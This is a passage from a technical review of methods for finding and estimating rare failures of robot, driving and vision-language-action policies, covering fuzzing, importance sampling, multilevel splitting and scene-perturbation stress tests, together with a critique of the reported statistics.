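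The driving policies of Uesato and colleagues failed about as often as these policies, and for those the failure predictor achieved a 198-fold gain. Although the tasks differ, this suggests that data from earlier failures can help much more than a general idea of what is difficult. Prior Random Testing has the advantage of needing neither training data nor access to the policy's rewards.

MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and the quality-diversity search use the reward, which a policy is trained to maximize, as a graded score. In the cart-and-pole task, every successful run earns the same reward, so the score cannot distinguish between successful runs, and all three methods did worse than random testing. For the lunar lander, some safe starts near the middle of the range earn low rewards and can mislead the search. In the mountain-car task, where a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley,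 low rewards surround the failure region. MDPFuzz found this region after only 96 tests, while Prior Random Testing started in the wrong place because the failures were slightly away from the center of the range.

The figure of 96 excludes the 2,000 successful random tests that MDPFuzz started with. At a failure rate of 0.056%, a tester would expect to find about one failure while collecting them. If those tests are counted, MDPFuzz has almost no advantage over random testing here.

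Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of policies trained with several algorithms on the first three tasks. In each task, the policies' failures clustered in similar places, usually where the task was hardest. This gives some support to the assumption that related policies fail in related places. The policies also had isolated failures away from these clusters, which a tester's knowledge of the task would not help to find.

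### Fuzzers and random testing under equal time

Fuzzing tests a program with many generated or slightly altered inputs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran five fuzzers and random testing for 12 hours each on three policies, with five runs per method. They counted a failure only if a second, independently trained policy succeeded in the same scenario, which excludes impossible tasks.

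The policies failed in 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of 1,000 random tests, far more often than those in the studies by Uesato and Lin. The table gives the average number of distinct failures.

| Method | Mountain car (1.1%) | Two-legged walker (1.6%) | City driving (7.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
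| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Only MDPFuzz found more failures than random testing on all three tasks. It found 2% more on the mountain car, 49% more on the walker and 85% more in city driving, where its results varied greatly between runs. The other fuzzers found fewer failures than random testing on both simpler tasks.

Much of this comes from computing time. On the walker, 5.6% of the quality-diversity search's tests produced a distinct failure, compared with 1.8% for random testing. But random testing ran 445,000 tests in 12 hours, and the quality-diversity search ran only 132,000. A random test of the walker took about a tenth of a second, so even a short calculation between tests greatly reduced the number that could be run. In the driving simulator, a test took about 18 seconds and every method completed between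 1,900 and 2,400 tests, so the choice of tests mattered more than the speed of choosing them.

CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped early on the first two tasks because they discard starting scenarios as they go. On the walker, CureFuzz started with 1,000 scenarios and found exactly 1,000 failures in every run, probably one from each scenario before it ran out.

MDPFuzz looks much better here than in the cart-and-pole test, where it needed almost five times as many tests as random testing to find its first failure. Kang and colleagues used a newer version, but the two studies also measure different things. When more than 1% of random tests fail, any method soon finds a first failure. MDPFuzz can then find many more by slightly changing the failing test, because failures cluster. This clustering does not help a tester who has yet to find any failure.

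MDPFuzz also produces many similar failures. Kang and colleagues count two failures as distinct if the starting scenario or the motion differs at all. When they grouped the motions by similarity, MDPFuzz's driving failures formed only 2 groups on average, compared with 6.2 for random testing and 10.4 for G-Model, which uses a generative network to propose unusual scenarios.

The variety of failures seems to matter when retraining a policy to repair it. Kang and colleagues retrained the walker on the failures from each method and retested it with all six. Although SeqDivFuzz had found fewer than 100 failures, retraining on them reduced the number that every method found by 2% to 80%. After retraining on CureFuzz's failures, random testing found 48% more than before. The study repaired only one kind of policy, so it doesn't establish which method is best for repair.

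### A quadruped that rarely fails

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied rarer failures on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot. Its walking policy failed in 0.0358% of rollouts, or about once in 2,800. The tester places a bump or hollow near the robot at each step, choosing from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. An evaluation lasts up to 30 steps, so there are $10^{120}$ possible disturbance sequences.

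The criticality world model is a small network that predicts the risk of failure from the robot's state and the next piece of terrain. Despite its name, it does not simulate the robot's future. It learns from rollouts of the current policy, unlike the predictor of Uesato and colleagues. To train the model, He and colleagues labeled the last four steps before a failure as dangerous and used only a small sample of the safe steps, because these far outnumbered the dangerous ones.

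At each step of a test, the model scores all 10,000 pieces of terrain, and the tester chooses one with probability proportional to its score, with a 1% share of uniform sampling mixed in. If no piece scores above 0.3, the tester chooses uniformly. Each step's weight is the uniform probability of the chosen piece divided by the probability the tester used, and a rollout's weight is the product of its step weights. For example, if the tester was ten times as likely to choose the piece as under uniform sampling at each of two steps, and chose uniformly at the rest, a failure in that rollout counts as one hundredth of a failure. The average of these weighted failures over all rollouts estimates the failure probability on uniformly random terrain.

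He and colleagues used about 120,000 such rollouts to evaluate each version of the policy. They did not directly compare the search with random sampling, but their results allow a rough comparison. The original policy failed at least 681 times in the guided tests, which is at least 16 times the roughly 43 failures expected from the same number of uniform rollouts. The precision of the estimate may improve by a smaller factor because the failures have unequal weights.

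They mainly aimed to improve the policy. They trained a specialist policy on the dangerous terrain and used the criticality model to choose, at each moment, whether the specialist or the original policy controlled the robot. This lowered the failure rate from 0.0358% to 0.0248% within three rounds of training. The best result from retraining on random terrain was 0.0357%. The two procedures also used different training settings, so the choice of terrain may explain only part of the difference.

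After six rounds, the failure rate was 0.0243%. He et al. then lowered the risk score at which the specialist takes over, using separate rollouts to choose the new value, and the rate fell to 0.0147%. This change required no further training and accounted for almost half of the total reduction.

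## Estimating how rare the failures are

He and colleagues would have greatly overstated how often the quadruped falls if they hadn't weighted their results. The error can be much larger. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested a simulated car that turned left at an intersection while an adversary drove another car. The trained adversary caused a crash in 75% of its runs, but the crash probability was only 1.7 in a million when the other car behaved normally.

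Counting failures can also be misleading. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that did not affect the car's driving.

Adaptive stress testing gives a probability density for each failing sequence. Lipkis and Agogino warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that engineers can mistake this density for a very low risk. Suppose a run has 50 gusts of wind, each following a standard normal distribution. The most likely sequence, with no wind at all, has a density of about $10^{-20}$. A failure with a density of $10^{-22}$ may therefore be fairly ordinary, and many similar sequences may fail too.

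### Importance sampling

Importance sampling corrects for the way the tester chose the tests. Suppose scenarios occur in use with density $\mu(\theta)$, but the tester draws them from another density, $r(\theta)$, called the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by $r$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$p=\int y(\theta)\,\mu(\theta)\,d\theta=\int y(\theta)\,\frac{\mu(\theta)}{r(\theta)}\,r(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

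The right-hand side is the average of $y\mu/r$ over scenarios drawn from $r$. The tester can therefore run $N$ such scenarios and compute

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\mu(\theta_i)}{r(\theta_i)} .$$

This estimate is correct on average for any proposal that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but the choice of proposal determines how much the estimate varies between sets of tests. Uesato and colleagues used the same correction for their humanoid.

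The ideal proposal draws only failing scenarios, in proportion to how often they occur in use, so $r=y\mu/p$. Every test then fails and has weight $p$, so a single test gives $p$ exactly. Adaptive methods try to approximate this proposal, because building it exactly requires already knowing $p$.

### What happens when the proposal misses a region

Suppose a robot arm fails in two separate regions. Dropping very slippery objects contributes 0.0001 to its failure probability, and knocking over very tall ones contributes 0.0003, for a total of 0.0004. A search has found only the slippery region, so the tester draws 90% of the tests from it and 10% from the everyday distribution.

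| In 1,000 tests | Slippery objects | Tall objects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 900 | 0.03 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.00011 | 10 |

In about 97% of repetitions, the tests include no failure with a tall object. The estimate is then 0.0001, with a standard error of about 1%, although the true value is four times as high. In the other 3%, one failure with a tall object adds $10/1000=0.01$ to the estimate, making it about 25 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but the tester runs only one.

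Dropping the everyday tests makes the estimate look even more precise. Every test now fails and has a weight of 0.0001, so the estimate is always 0.0001 and its standard error is zero. The standard error measures only how much the observed results vary, so it can't account for a region that the tests never reached.

Xu and colleagues probably saw this happen at an easier intersection, where 6.34% of ordinary runs ended in a crash. The cross-entropy method learned to cause crashes more often than their own method did, yet its estimate of the crash probability was close to zero for all five random seeds. They suspect the cross-entropy method concentrated on some kinds of crash and missed the rest.

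Lipkis and Agogino tested importance sampling on a simulated aircraft that drifts toward a runway in gusty wind and fails if it lands too far to the left or right. The aircraft doesn't steer, so they could calculate the exact failure probability, $4.0\times10^{-13}$. Random sampling would need about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure. They trained an adversary for 25,000 runs, then used it to guide 10 million more. The estimate was $3.3\times10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.4\times10^{-13}$. This single estimate is within one standard error of the true value, but they report that adversaries with too little training consistently led to underestimates.

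Their problem also shows why a tester should not mix failures within a run. The aircraft misses the runway if the wind keeps pushing it to one side. If the tester picks a side at random at every step, most of the gusts cancel out. Lipkis and Agogino instead propose picking one known failure for the whole run and computing the weight from the average density over all known failures.

Drawing 10% of the tests from everyday use, as in the robot-arm example, is a common safeguard called a defensive mixture. If a share $a$ of the tests comes from the guided distribution and the rest from everyday use, no weight can exceed $1/(1-a)$, which is 10 in the example. This limits the damage from a bad proposal but doesn't make the tall objects any easier to find. To address that problem, Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train several proposals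 together and penalise overlap so that they spread out over different failure regions. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, save tests by using the same results to fit both a model of the system and the proposal. Neither approach can guarantee that the tests reach every failure region.

Uneven weights also make each test less informative. He et al. ran 50 weighted trials on a physical arm that picked up a banana, and these were about as informative as 12.4 equally weighted trials. Their estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72% after they improved the policy. With so little information, an estimate near 11% has a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points.

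### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting doesn't need a proposal aimed at the failures. It approaches them in stages, using a graded score such as the robustness score $\rho$, which is negative when the policy fails. Let $\ell_1>\ell_2>\dots>\ell_m=0$ be a series of levels. Any run with a score below zero is also below all the earlier levels, so

$$p=\Pr(\rho<\ell_1)\times\Pr(\rho<\ell_2\mid\rho<\ell_1)\times\dots\times\Pr(\rho<0\mid\rho<\ell_{m-1}).$$

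Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a moderate number of runs, even if $p$ is tiny. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that the product of the estimated factors is correct on average when the levels are fixed in advance.

The adaptive version picks the levels as it goes. Zhang, Van den Broeck and Wang (2026), in *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints*, use it to find unlikely explanations of a dataset, but a tester can apply the same steps to a robot policy:

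1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the everyday distribution, run the policy on each and record the scores.
2. Set the next level so that the 100 lowest scores are below it. If that level would be negative, use zero instead.
3. Record the share of scenarios below the level, which is 0.1 except perhaps at the last stage.
4. Discard the scenarios above the level and replace them with copies of the survivors.
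5. Change each scenario slightly and run it again. Keep the change only if the score is still below the level and the change passes a further random check, which keeps the scenarios in proportion to how often they occur in use.
6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

Suppose the true failure probability is one in a million. Under ideal conditions, the method passes through six stages with a share of 0.1 each, since $0.1^6=10^{-6}$. With 1,000 runs per stage, the total is 6,000 runs. The relative variance of the estimated share at each stage is

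$$\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\times1000}=0.009 .$$

If the stages are independent, these variances approximately add, giving 0.054 for all six. The relative error is its square root, about 23%. Plain random sampling has a relative variance of about $1/(pN)$, so the same precision takes $1/(10^{-6}\times0.054)$, or about 18.5 million runs.

The ideal case assumes that the scenarios at each stage are independent. In practice, the copies start out identical and stay similar after one small change. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) identifies dependent samples as a drawback of subset simulation, a closely related method. If each scenario needs ten changes per stage to become nearly independent, the total rises to 51,000 runs, which is still about 360 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

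Very small changes leave the copies almost the same, while large ones usually push the score back above the level. The same trade-off applies to the sampling distance in the planner that removes bolts from tight holes.

When random disturbances occur during a run, a tester who can reset the simulator to a saved state can split the run itself. Each time a run first crosses a level, the tester saves the state and continues from it several times with new random disturbances. This produces a tree of simulated states, as planner-style search does, but also lets the tester calculate how likely the failures are.

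### When the score leads away from some failures

Like the cross-entropy method, splitting needs a graded score to guide it when failures are rare. A misleading score is more dangerous than none, because splitting still produces a plausible estimate. Suppose the arm drops slippery objects with probability 0.000001, and the score falls steadily as objects become more slippery. The arm also hits an obstacle with probability 0.000009, but the score stays high up to the edge of that failure region. In 99% of runs, none of the first 1,000 scenarios hits the obstacle. Splitting then keeps the scenarios with slippery objects and discards the rest, and small changes to the ones it kept never produce a collision. It estimates a failure probability of about one in a million instead of ten in a million.

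In the other 1% of cases, one of the initial scenarios hits the obstacle. It has one of the lowest scores, so the method copies it at every stage, and by the third stage scenarios that hit the obstacle make up most of the set. The estimate is then about 0.001, which is 100 times too high. As with importance sampling, the estimates are right on average, but almost all of them are too low.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) studies a similar case, a random process that can reach a rare event through an upper or a lower channel. In some runs of the algorithm, every path that reached the event used the same channel. Repeating the whole procedure can reveal this problem if the repetitions end in different regions, but not if they all miss the same one.

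The best possible score is the probability of eventually failing from the current state. In the simple models of *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models* (2014), this score kept the variance close to its ideal value. With cruder scores, the variance was higher and some results appeared biased, even with very large numbers of samples.

Companies that develop self-driving cars already use splitting methods. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that includes practitioners' views, recommends subset simulation for estimating the failure probability of driving systems. The practitioners said they use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many parameters are a major limitation.

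### RADIUM: moving samples with gradients

Gradients are one way to move samples through a space with many parameters. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, use them to find failures and repair the policy in alternation. For a given policy, they draw scenarios with a density proportional to

$$\mu(\theta)\,e^{-\tau[J^*-J(\theta)]_+},$$

where $J$ is the cost of a run, $J^*$ is the cost at which it counts as a failure, and $[\cdot]_+$ is a function that equals its input when the input is positive. At $\tau=0$ the scenarios follow the everyday distribution. As $\tau$ rises to 1, safe scenarios become rarer, and one whose cost is 3 below the threshold keeps only about 5% of its original density. The gradual change helps the samples spread over several kinds of failure. It doesn't give an estimate of $p$, however.

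RADIUM has a gradient-free version, which changes scenarios at random, and a gradient-based version, which moves each scenario in a promising direction with some random noise added. The gradient-based version finds that direction using a simulator that can calculate how a small change in any parameter affects the cost. Both versions reject some moves so that the samples follow the intended density.

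Dawson and colleagues compared RADIUM's gradient-based and gradient-free versions in 12 environments, using the same number of simulations for each. They measured the failure rate of the repaired policies on 1,000 random scenarios, so the comparison covers repair as well as search. On tasks without cameras, which had up to 1,280 uncertain parameters, the gradient-based version led to lower failure rates. On tasks with cameras, objects that hide one another can make the gradients unreliable, and an ordinary gradient search did no better than a gradient-free one. RADIUM's gradient-based version could reject bad steps, and it beat the gradient-free version on some of these tasks.

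The gradient-based version at best halved the number of iterations needed, but computing gradients made each simulation 2.5 to 4.7 times slower on the driving and drone tasks with cameras. On those tasks, the gradient-based version may therefore take longer to reach the same result.

A driving policy was also tested on a small race car with a depth camera, in 20 random scenarios before the repair and 20 after it.

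| Failure rate | 1,000 simulated runs | 20 physical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 4.4% | 25% |
| Repaired policy | 0.6% | 5% |

The physical robot failed five times before the repair and once after it. If the repair had made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 18% of the time. The evidence that the simulator underestimated the failure rate is stronger. If the original policy failed 4.4% of the time, five or more failures in 20 runs would occur about 0.1% of the time. Even a very precise estimate of $p$ from a simulator may therefore be far from the real robot's failure probability.

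### Estimating crash rates for driving

Xu and colleagues build their proposal one step at a time. Their method learns an estimate $v(s)$ of the crash probability from each state $s$. If a move $x$ by the other car leads to state $s'$, the adversary chooses it with probability

$$r(x\mid s)=\mu(x\mid s)\,\frac{v(s')}{v(s)} .$$

A move that raises the crash probability from 1% to 10% becomes ten times as likely as in normal driving. If $v$ were exact, every run would end in a crash. The weights of the steps would multiply to

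$$\frac{v(s_0)}{v(s_1)}\times\frac{v(s_1)}{v(s_2)}\times\dots\times\frac{v(s_{T-1})}{1}=v(s_0)=p,$$

which is the ideal weight from before.

At the intersection with a crash probability of 1.7 in a million, the estimate settled after about 1,000 runs. Random sampling would need 1.76 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. But across five random seeds, the estimates averaged about 2.8 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so the method gave the order of magnitude at best. It also needed a wider starting distribution to produce its first crashes. The tested car only followed its lane at a constant speed.

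This method had a root mean squared error of 3.1 in a million, while always guessing zero would have given 1.7 in a million. Root mean squared error is a poor guide for rare events because it barely penalises an estimate of zero.

Researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, estimated the rate of near-accidents in simulations based on real driving. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, in *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, used 44,911 recorded segments and set the threshold for a near-accident so that 1% of them qualified. Their method works as follows:

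1. Compress the description of each segment to 12 numbers.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the shortest time to collision in the segments tested so far.
3. Choose the next segments to reduce the uncertainty about which ones are near-accidents. A full test uses 32 simulated runs, but the method can also choose a cheaper test with five.
4. After tests worth 50 full ones, use the model as a proposal for importance sampling and draw about 2,250 segments from it.

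The final sample contained 51% of all the near-accidents, compared with 4.8% for random sampling and 9.6% for the cross-entropy method. By its last batch, the cross-entropy method was choosing segments with short times to collision, but Sinha and colleagues explain that it had narrowed to a subset of the failures.

They also report that their method reduced the variance of the estimated rate about 15-fold compared with random sampling. This probably overstates the gain. Drawing 2,250 segments uniformly should give a relative variance of about 0.044, but they report 0.135 for their random baseline, perhaps because it drew segments according to random scores. Their method's relative variance of 0.0085 is about a fifth of 0.044, which reduces the relative error of the estimate from 21% to 9%. The method needs a graded score, and they tested it on an event that occurs in 1% of segments, which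 is far more common than the crashes at Xu's intersection.

### Certifying a set of starting states

An estimate may be too low by chance, so an engineer often wants an upper limit on the failure probability instead. Dietrich and colleagues calculate such a limit for a set of starting states that a simplified model predicts to be safe. In one of their examples, the set contains the positions and speeds from which a car should be able to brake in time. The set assumes braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car manages only 3 m/s². Their procedure has an exploratory part and a certifying part:

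1. Test starting states inside the set and fit a Gaussian process that predicts failure. Most tests go where the prediction is uncertain and close to the boundary between success and failure, and some are random.
2. Draw a simple shape around the predicted failures.
3. Draw $N$ new states, a share $a$ from this shape and the rest from the everyday distribution.
4. Run the tests, weight the failures and calculate the upper limit.

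With probability at least $1-\delta$, the failure probability satisfies

$$p\le\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-a},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the average of the weighted outcomes and $V$ is their sample variance. The second term shrinks when the proposal matches the failures well. The last term contains the largest possible weight, so relying more on the guided tests has a cost.

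Dietrich and colleagues applied this to a simulated quadrotor, described by 12 state variables, that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million tests and $\delta$ set to one in a million, the upper limit was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary random sampling and a true failure probability of about 1.37%. The improvement is small, and the million tests were in addition to the exploration. The learned shape missed some failures, but the limit remained valid because 85% of the tests came from the everyday distribution.

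The guarantee applies only to the new tests in step 3. The tester has to fix the proposal before drawing them and can't count the earlier tests, because the search chose those based on previous results.

### What zero failures permits one to claim

If 10,000 independent random runs produce no failures, the upper limit on $p$ is 0.03% at 95% confidence. A single failure raises the limit to 0.047%. These limits apply only to the policy version, simulator and scenario distribution used in the runs.

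They also assume that the tester did not pick the policy because of its clean record. Suppose an engineer tests 20 versions that each fail 0.03% of the time, with 10,000 runs per version. There is a 64% chance that at least one version will show no failures in its runs. The engineer would need new random runs to make a claim about that version. A repaired policy also needs new random runs because, as Dawson and colleagues warn, it may handle every failure found so far and still be vulnerable to others.

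If an adaptive search runs 10,000 tests without finding a failure, the tester can't put an upper bound on $p$ from that count alone. The search may have tested only slippery objects, while the policy fails with tall ones. Estimating or bounding $p$ then requires an assumption about the untested scenarios. Part-X's estimates of the failing volume, for example, rely on Gaussian process models.

With a defensive mixture, the tester can make a claim without such an assumption. If a fixed share $1-a$ of the tests comes from the everyday distribution, each test fails with probability at least $(1-a)p$. With no failures in $N$ independent tests, the limit at 95% confidence is therefore about

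$$p\le\frac{3}{(1-a)N}.$$

For 10,000 tests, half of them guided, this gives a bound of 0.06%. The tester could have made the same claim after 5,000 random runs alone, so the guided half doesn't strengthen the guarantee, although it may have been much more likely to find a failure. The general bound of Dietrich and colleagues is weaker here, at about 0.17%.

Lipkis and Agogino suggest checking importance sampling with a separate set of plain random tests. Even if none of these tests fails, they give an upper limit on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about three million random runs without a failure, no matter how many guided tests the policy has also passed.

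## Tests of manipulation policies, including vision-language-action models

Robot manipulation policies are still far from failure rates of one in a million. Many of them fail in several percent of tests, and much more often when the scene changes.

Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", into movements. Engineers make a VLA by taking a neural network trained on internet images and text and training it further on recorded robot demonstrations. Some VLAs generate an action piece by piece, as a language model generates words. Others, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, start from random numbers and gradually turn them into an action.

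A tester can change anything these policies receive as input. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds seven kinds of change to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks: moving the camera, starting the arm in a different pose, rewording the instruction, altering the lighting, changing the background, blurring the images, and moving or adding objects. Many of the changes are small, such as using "grasp" instead of "pick up" in an instruction (*Libra-VLA*, 2026).

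### How often current policies fail

The table gives success rates in percent for three policies. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, an open-source VLA. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports the results for π0.5 and for a new policy, also called ΔWAM, that learns both to act and to predict how the scene will change. The scenario counts come from *DIVA* (2026).

| What changes | Scenarios | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | ΔWAM |
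|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.1 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Camera | 1,599 | 59.7 | 75.4 | 60.9 |
| Arm's starting pose | 1,550 | 37.2 | 77.5 | 96.2 |
| Wording | 1,537 | 81.5 | 85.6 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 85.8 | 96.9 | 86.8 |
| Background | 1,076 | 92.4 | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 76.7 | 89.7 | 96.4 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 58.4 |

Across the changed scenarios, π0.5 succeeded 85.7% of the time, so it failed in about one trial in seven and random tests find a failure almost at once. By comparison, the humanoid policy that Uesato and colleagues tested failed about once in 110,000 trials. Even with no changes to the scenario, π0.5 failed about 3% of the time.

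*ΔWAM* reports an overall success rate of 87.8% for its own policy, which would put that policy ahead of π0.5. But weighting the paper's seven results by the number of scenarios of each kind gives an overall rate of only about 83%.

These rates depend on how the policies were trained. *DIVA* explains that the official rules allow training only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, so the policies have never seen the changed scenes. Training on more varied scenes would probably help. Each policy runs each scenario only once, so a failure doesn't show whether the policy always fails there.

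Policies differ in which changes lower their success rate most. ΔWAM performs well with a new starting pose but badly with a new layout, while π0.5 does better with a new layout than with a new pose. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lost only 1.6 percentage points under new lighting, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. The one in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded 69.7% of the time with a moved camera. A tester who knows where one VLA fails may therefore look in the wrong place for another's failures. LIBERO-Plus's difficulty levels have the same problem because, according to *See What Matters* (2026), they depend on how many of four particular models solved each task.

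Two-arm tasks are harder. *ΔWAM* reports overall success rates of 58.6% for π0.5 and 79.3% for its own policy on a similar set of changes to these tasks. When the camera was moved, no policy in that comparison succeeded more than 45.6% of the time.

### Failures that need a different kind of test

More tests of the same kind can still miss a serious weakness. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only 15.6 percentage points. This is weak evidence that it understands language well, because on one group of tasks the success rate barely changed when they removed the instruction altogether. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the policies they examined tended to go for the original object.

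Rewording an instruction can't reveal that a policy ignores it, because the policy can still do the right thing. The tester has to change what the right action is. No search method would find this failure in a scenario space that contains only rewordings.

In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started tests from states in which something had already gone wrong. They collected these states by running six policies on LIBERO tasks and saving the simulator's state when a mistake occurred. The resulting 2,178 scenarios range from a missed grasp to an object that blocks the way. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94.5% to 98.4% of the standard tests, depending on the group of tasks, but in only 15.6% to 32.6% of those that began after a mistake.

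OpenVLA-OFT recovered 39% to 57% of the time when the robot only had to try again, but less than 9% of the time when the robot first had to clear something out of the way. Liu and colleagues also trained the model on human demonstrations of recovery, which raised its success rate by at most 4.3 percentage points on any group of tasks.

These scenarios come from cases where a policy had already gone wrong, so the results don't show how often that happens. They suggest that a disturbance sequence may need to cause only one early mistake, since the policy will often fail to recover by itself.

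### Quality-diversity search

When failures are this common, the harder task is to find different kinds of failure without running too many tests. Quality-diversity search is designed for this. It sorts scenarios into a grid of types and keeps the worst one found in each cell:

1. Choose a few features that describe a scenario or the policy's response to it, and divide their ranges into a grid.
2. Propose a new scenario, often by changing one already in the grid.
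3. Run the policy and work out which cell the scenario belongs to.
4. Store the scenario if the cell is empty or if the policy fails more often there than in the stored scenario.

Suppose the grid sorts objects by friction and height. Once the search has found a bad failure with a short, slippery object, similar failures in the same cell add nothing. The first failure with a tall object fills a new cell, even if the policy fails less often there.

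Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to three VLAs. They searched over 25 numbers that set the object positions, camera, light and colors in LIBERO scenes. If a change made the instruction false, for example by moving the bowl away from the plate, a repair step moved the objects back just far enough to make it true again. The two numbers that define their grid captured about half of the variation in the policy's internal activity, so scenarios in the same cell may still differ in important ways.

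CMA-ES proposed eight scenarios at a time. With only four rollouts per scenario, many scenarios have the same failure rate, which gives CMA-ES little guidance. Each cell therefore has a threshold $t$, which starts at zero. A scenario's score is its failure rate $q$ minus the threshold, and after each test the threshold becomes

$$t_{\text{new}}=0.9\,t+0.1\max(q,t).$$

Suppose the policy fails three out of four rollouts in a scenario. The first such scenario in a cell scores 0.75, but after four of them the cell's threshold has risen enough that a fifth scores only 0.49. CMA-ES then ranks the fifth below a scenario in an empty cell where the policy fails half the time, which scores 0.5. If no scenario in a batch scores above zero, the search restarts from the hardest scenario in some occupied cell.

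### What the grid added

Each search had 3,200 rollouts, enough to run 800 scenarios four times each. Zhao and colleagues counted a scenario only if the policy failed at least once and succeeded at least once.

Uniform sampling over the full ranges produced an average of 0 such scenarios for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. It did badly because the policies failed consistently in most of the scenes it generated. It would have succeeded almost immediately if the goal had been to find any failure at all.

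The main comparison used two other baselines. One made small random changes to the standard scene, and the other used CMA-ES to maximize the failure rate without a grid. All three methods found hundreds of scenarios. Ordinary CMA-ES found about as many as the quality-diversity search for π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, but fewer for π0.5. Its scenarios clustered around a few layouts and camera positions. The quality-diversity search found the most varied scenarios for all three policies.

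Zhao and colleagues measured variety by comparing the first camera image of each scenario. Two scenarios can look very different but fail for the same reason, for example when the tables are different colors but the camera angle causes both failures. The 800 scenarios could fill at most 8% of the grid's cells.

They then trained each policy further on its own successful rollouts in the difficult scenarios. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, over the standard tasks and held-out scenarios from all three searches.

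| Policy | Before | Random changes | CMA-ES | Quality-diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.3 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 79.2 |
| π0.5 | 67.2 | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.9 |

Variety seems to have helped OpenVLA-OFT most. For π0.5, training on the CMA-ES scenarios worked almost as well, and each of the two methods did best on scenarios from its own search. After training on the quality-diversity scenarios, however, π0-FAST's success rate on the standard tasks fell from 96.8% to 89.6%.

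### Changing an object's shape

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for object shapes that make a policy fail:

1. Choose some points on the object to move, called handles, and others to hold still. A vision-language model can choose them from pictures of the object, or a person can.
2. Move the handles by random amounts and compute a smooth new shape for each set of moves.
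3. Run the policy on each shape in simulation, with the object in many different poses.
4. Keep the shapes with the lowest success rates, copy them, change some of their handles and repeat.

They compared this search with random changes on 22 household objects, using a learned method that predicts where to grasp. With handles chosen by the vision-language model, random changes reduced the success rate by 65.1% on average, and the search reduced it by 76.3%. If the robot originally grasped an object 80% of the time, its success rate would fall to 28% with random changes and 19% with the search. With handles chosen at random from a list of candidates, the reductions were 63.3% for random changes and 68.4% for the search.

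Random changes alone therefore caused most of the drop in success. The search was more useful for making failures worse than for finding them. When Goel and colleagues limited how far the handles could move, the search still reduced success by 58.3%, so the failures did not depend on large distortions.

### Reinforcement learning over scene changes

*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024), first released as *RoboFail*, trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. In the simpler version, the adversary applies changes from a fixed list, such as a black table, a red cube or dimmer light, one after another until the manipulation policy fails. It is rewarded for a failure and penalized for a success or for repeating the same change.

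After training, the adversary assigns a probability to each change. These probabilities always add up to 1, so they can only rank the changes, although Sagar and colleagues interpret them as failure probabilities. For example, if the policy fails equally often under each of 21 changes and the adversary assigns them equal probabilities, each gets 4.8%, whether the policy fails 10% of the time or 90%.

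The other version can also evaluate changes that nobody has tried. It trains a network on labeled rollouts to represent each scene as 512 numbers, with failures close to other failures and far from successes. The adversary then searches this space without running the robot, which saves time. It counts a point as a failure if the nearest labeled rollout is a failure, so it could miss a failure unlike any in the data.

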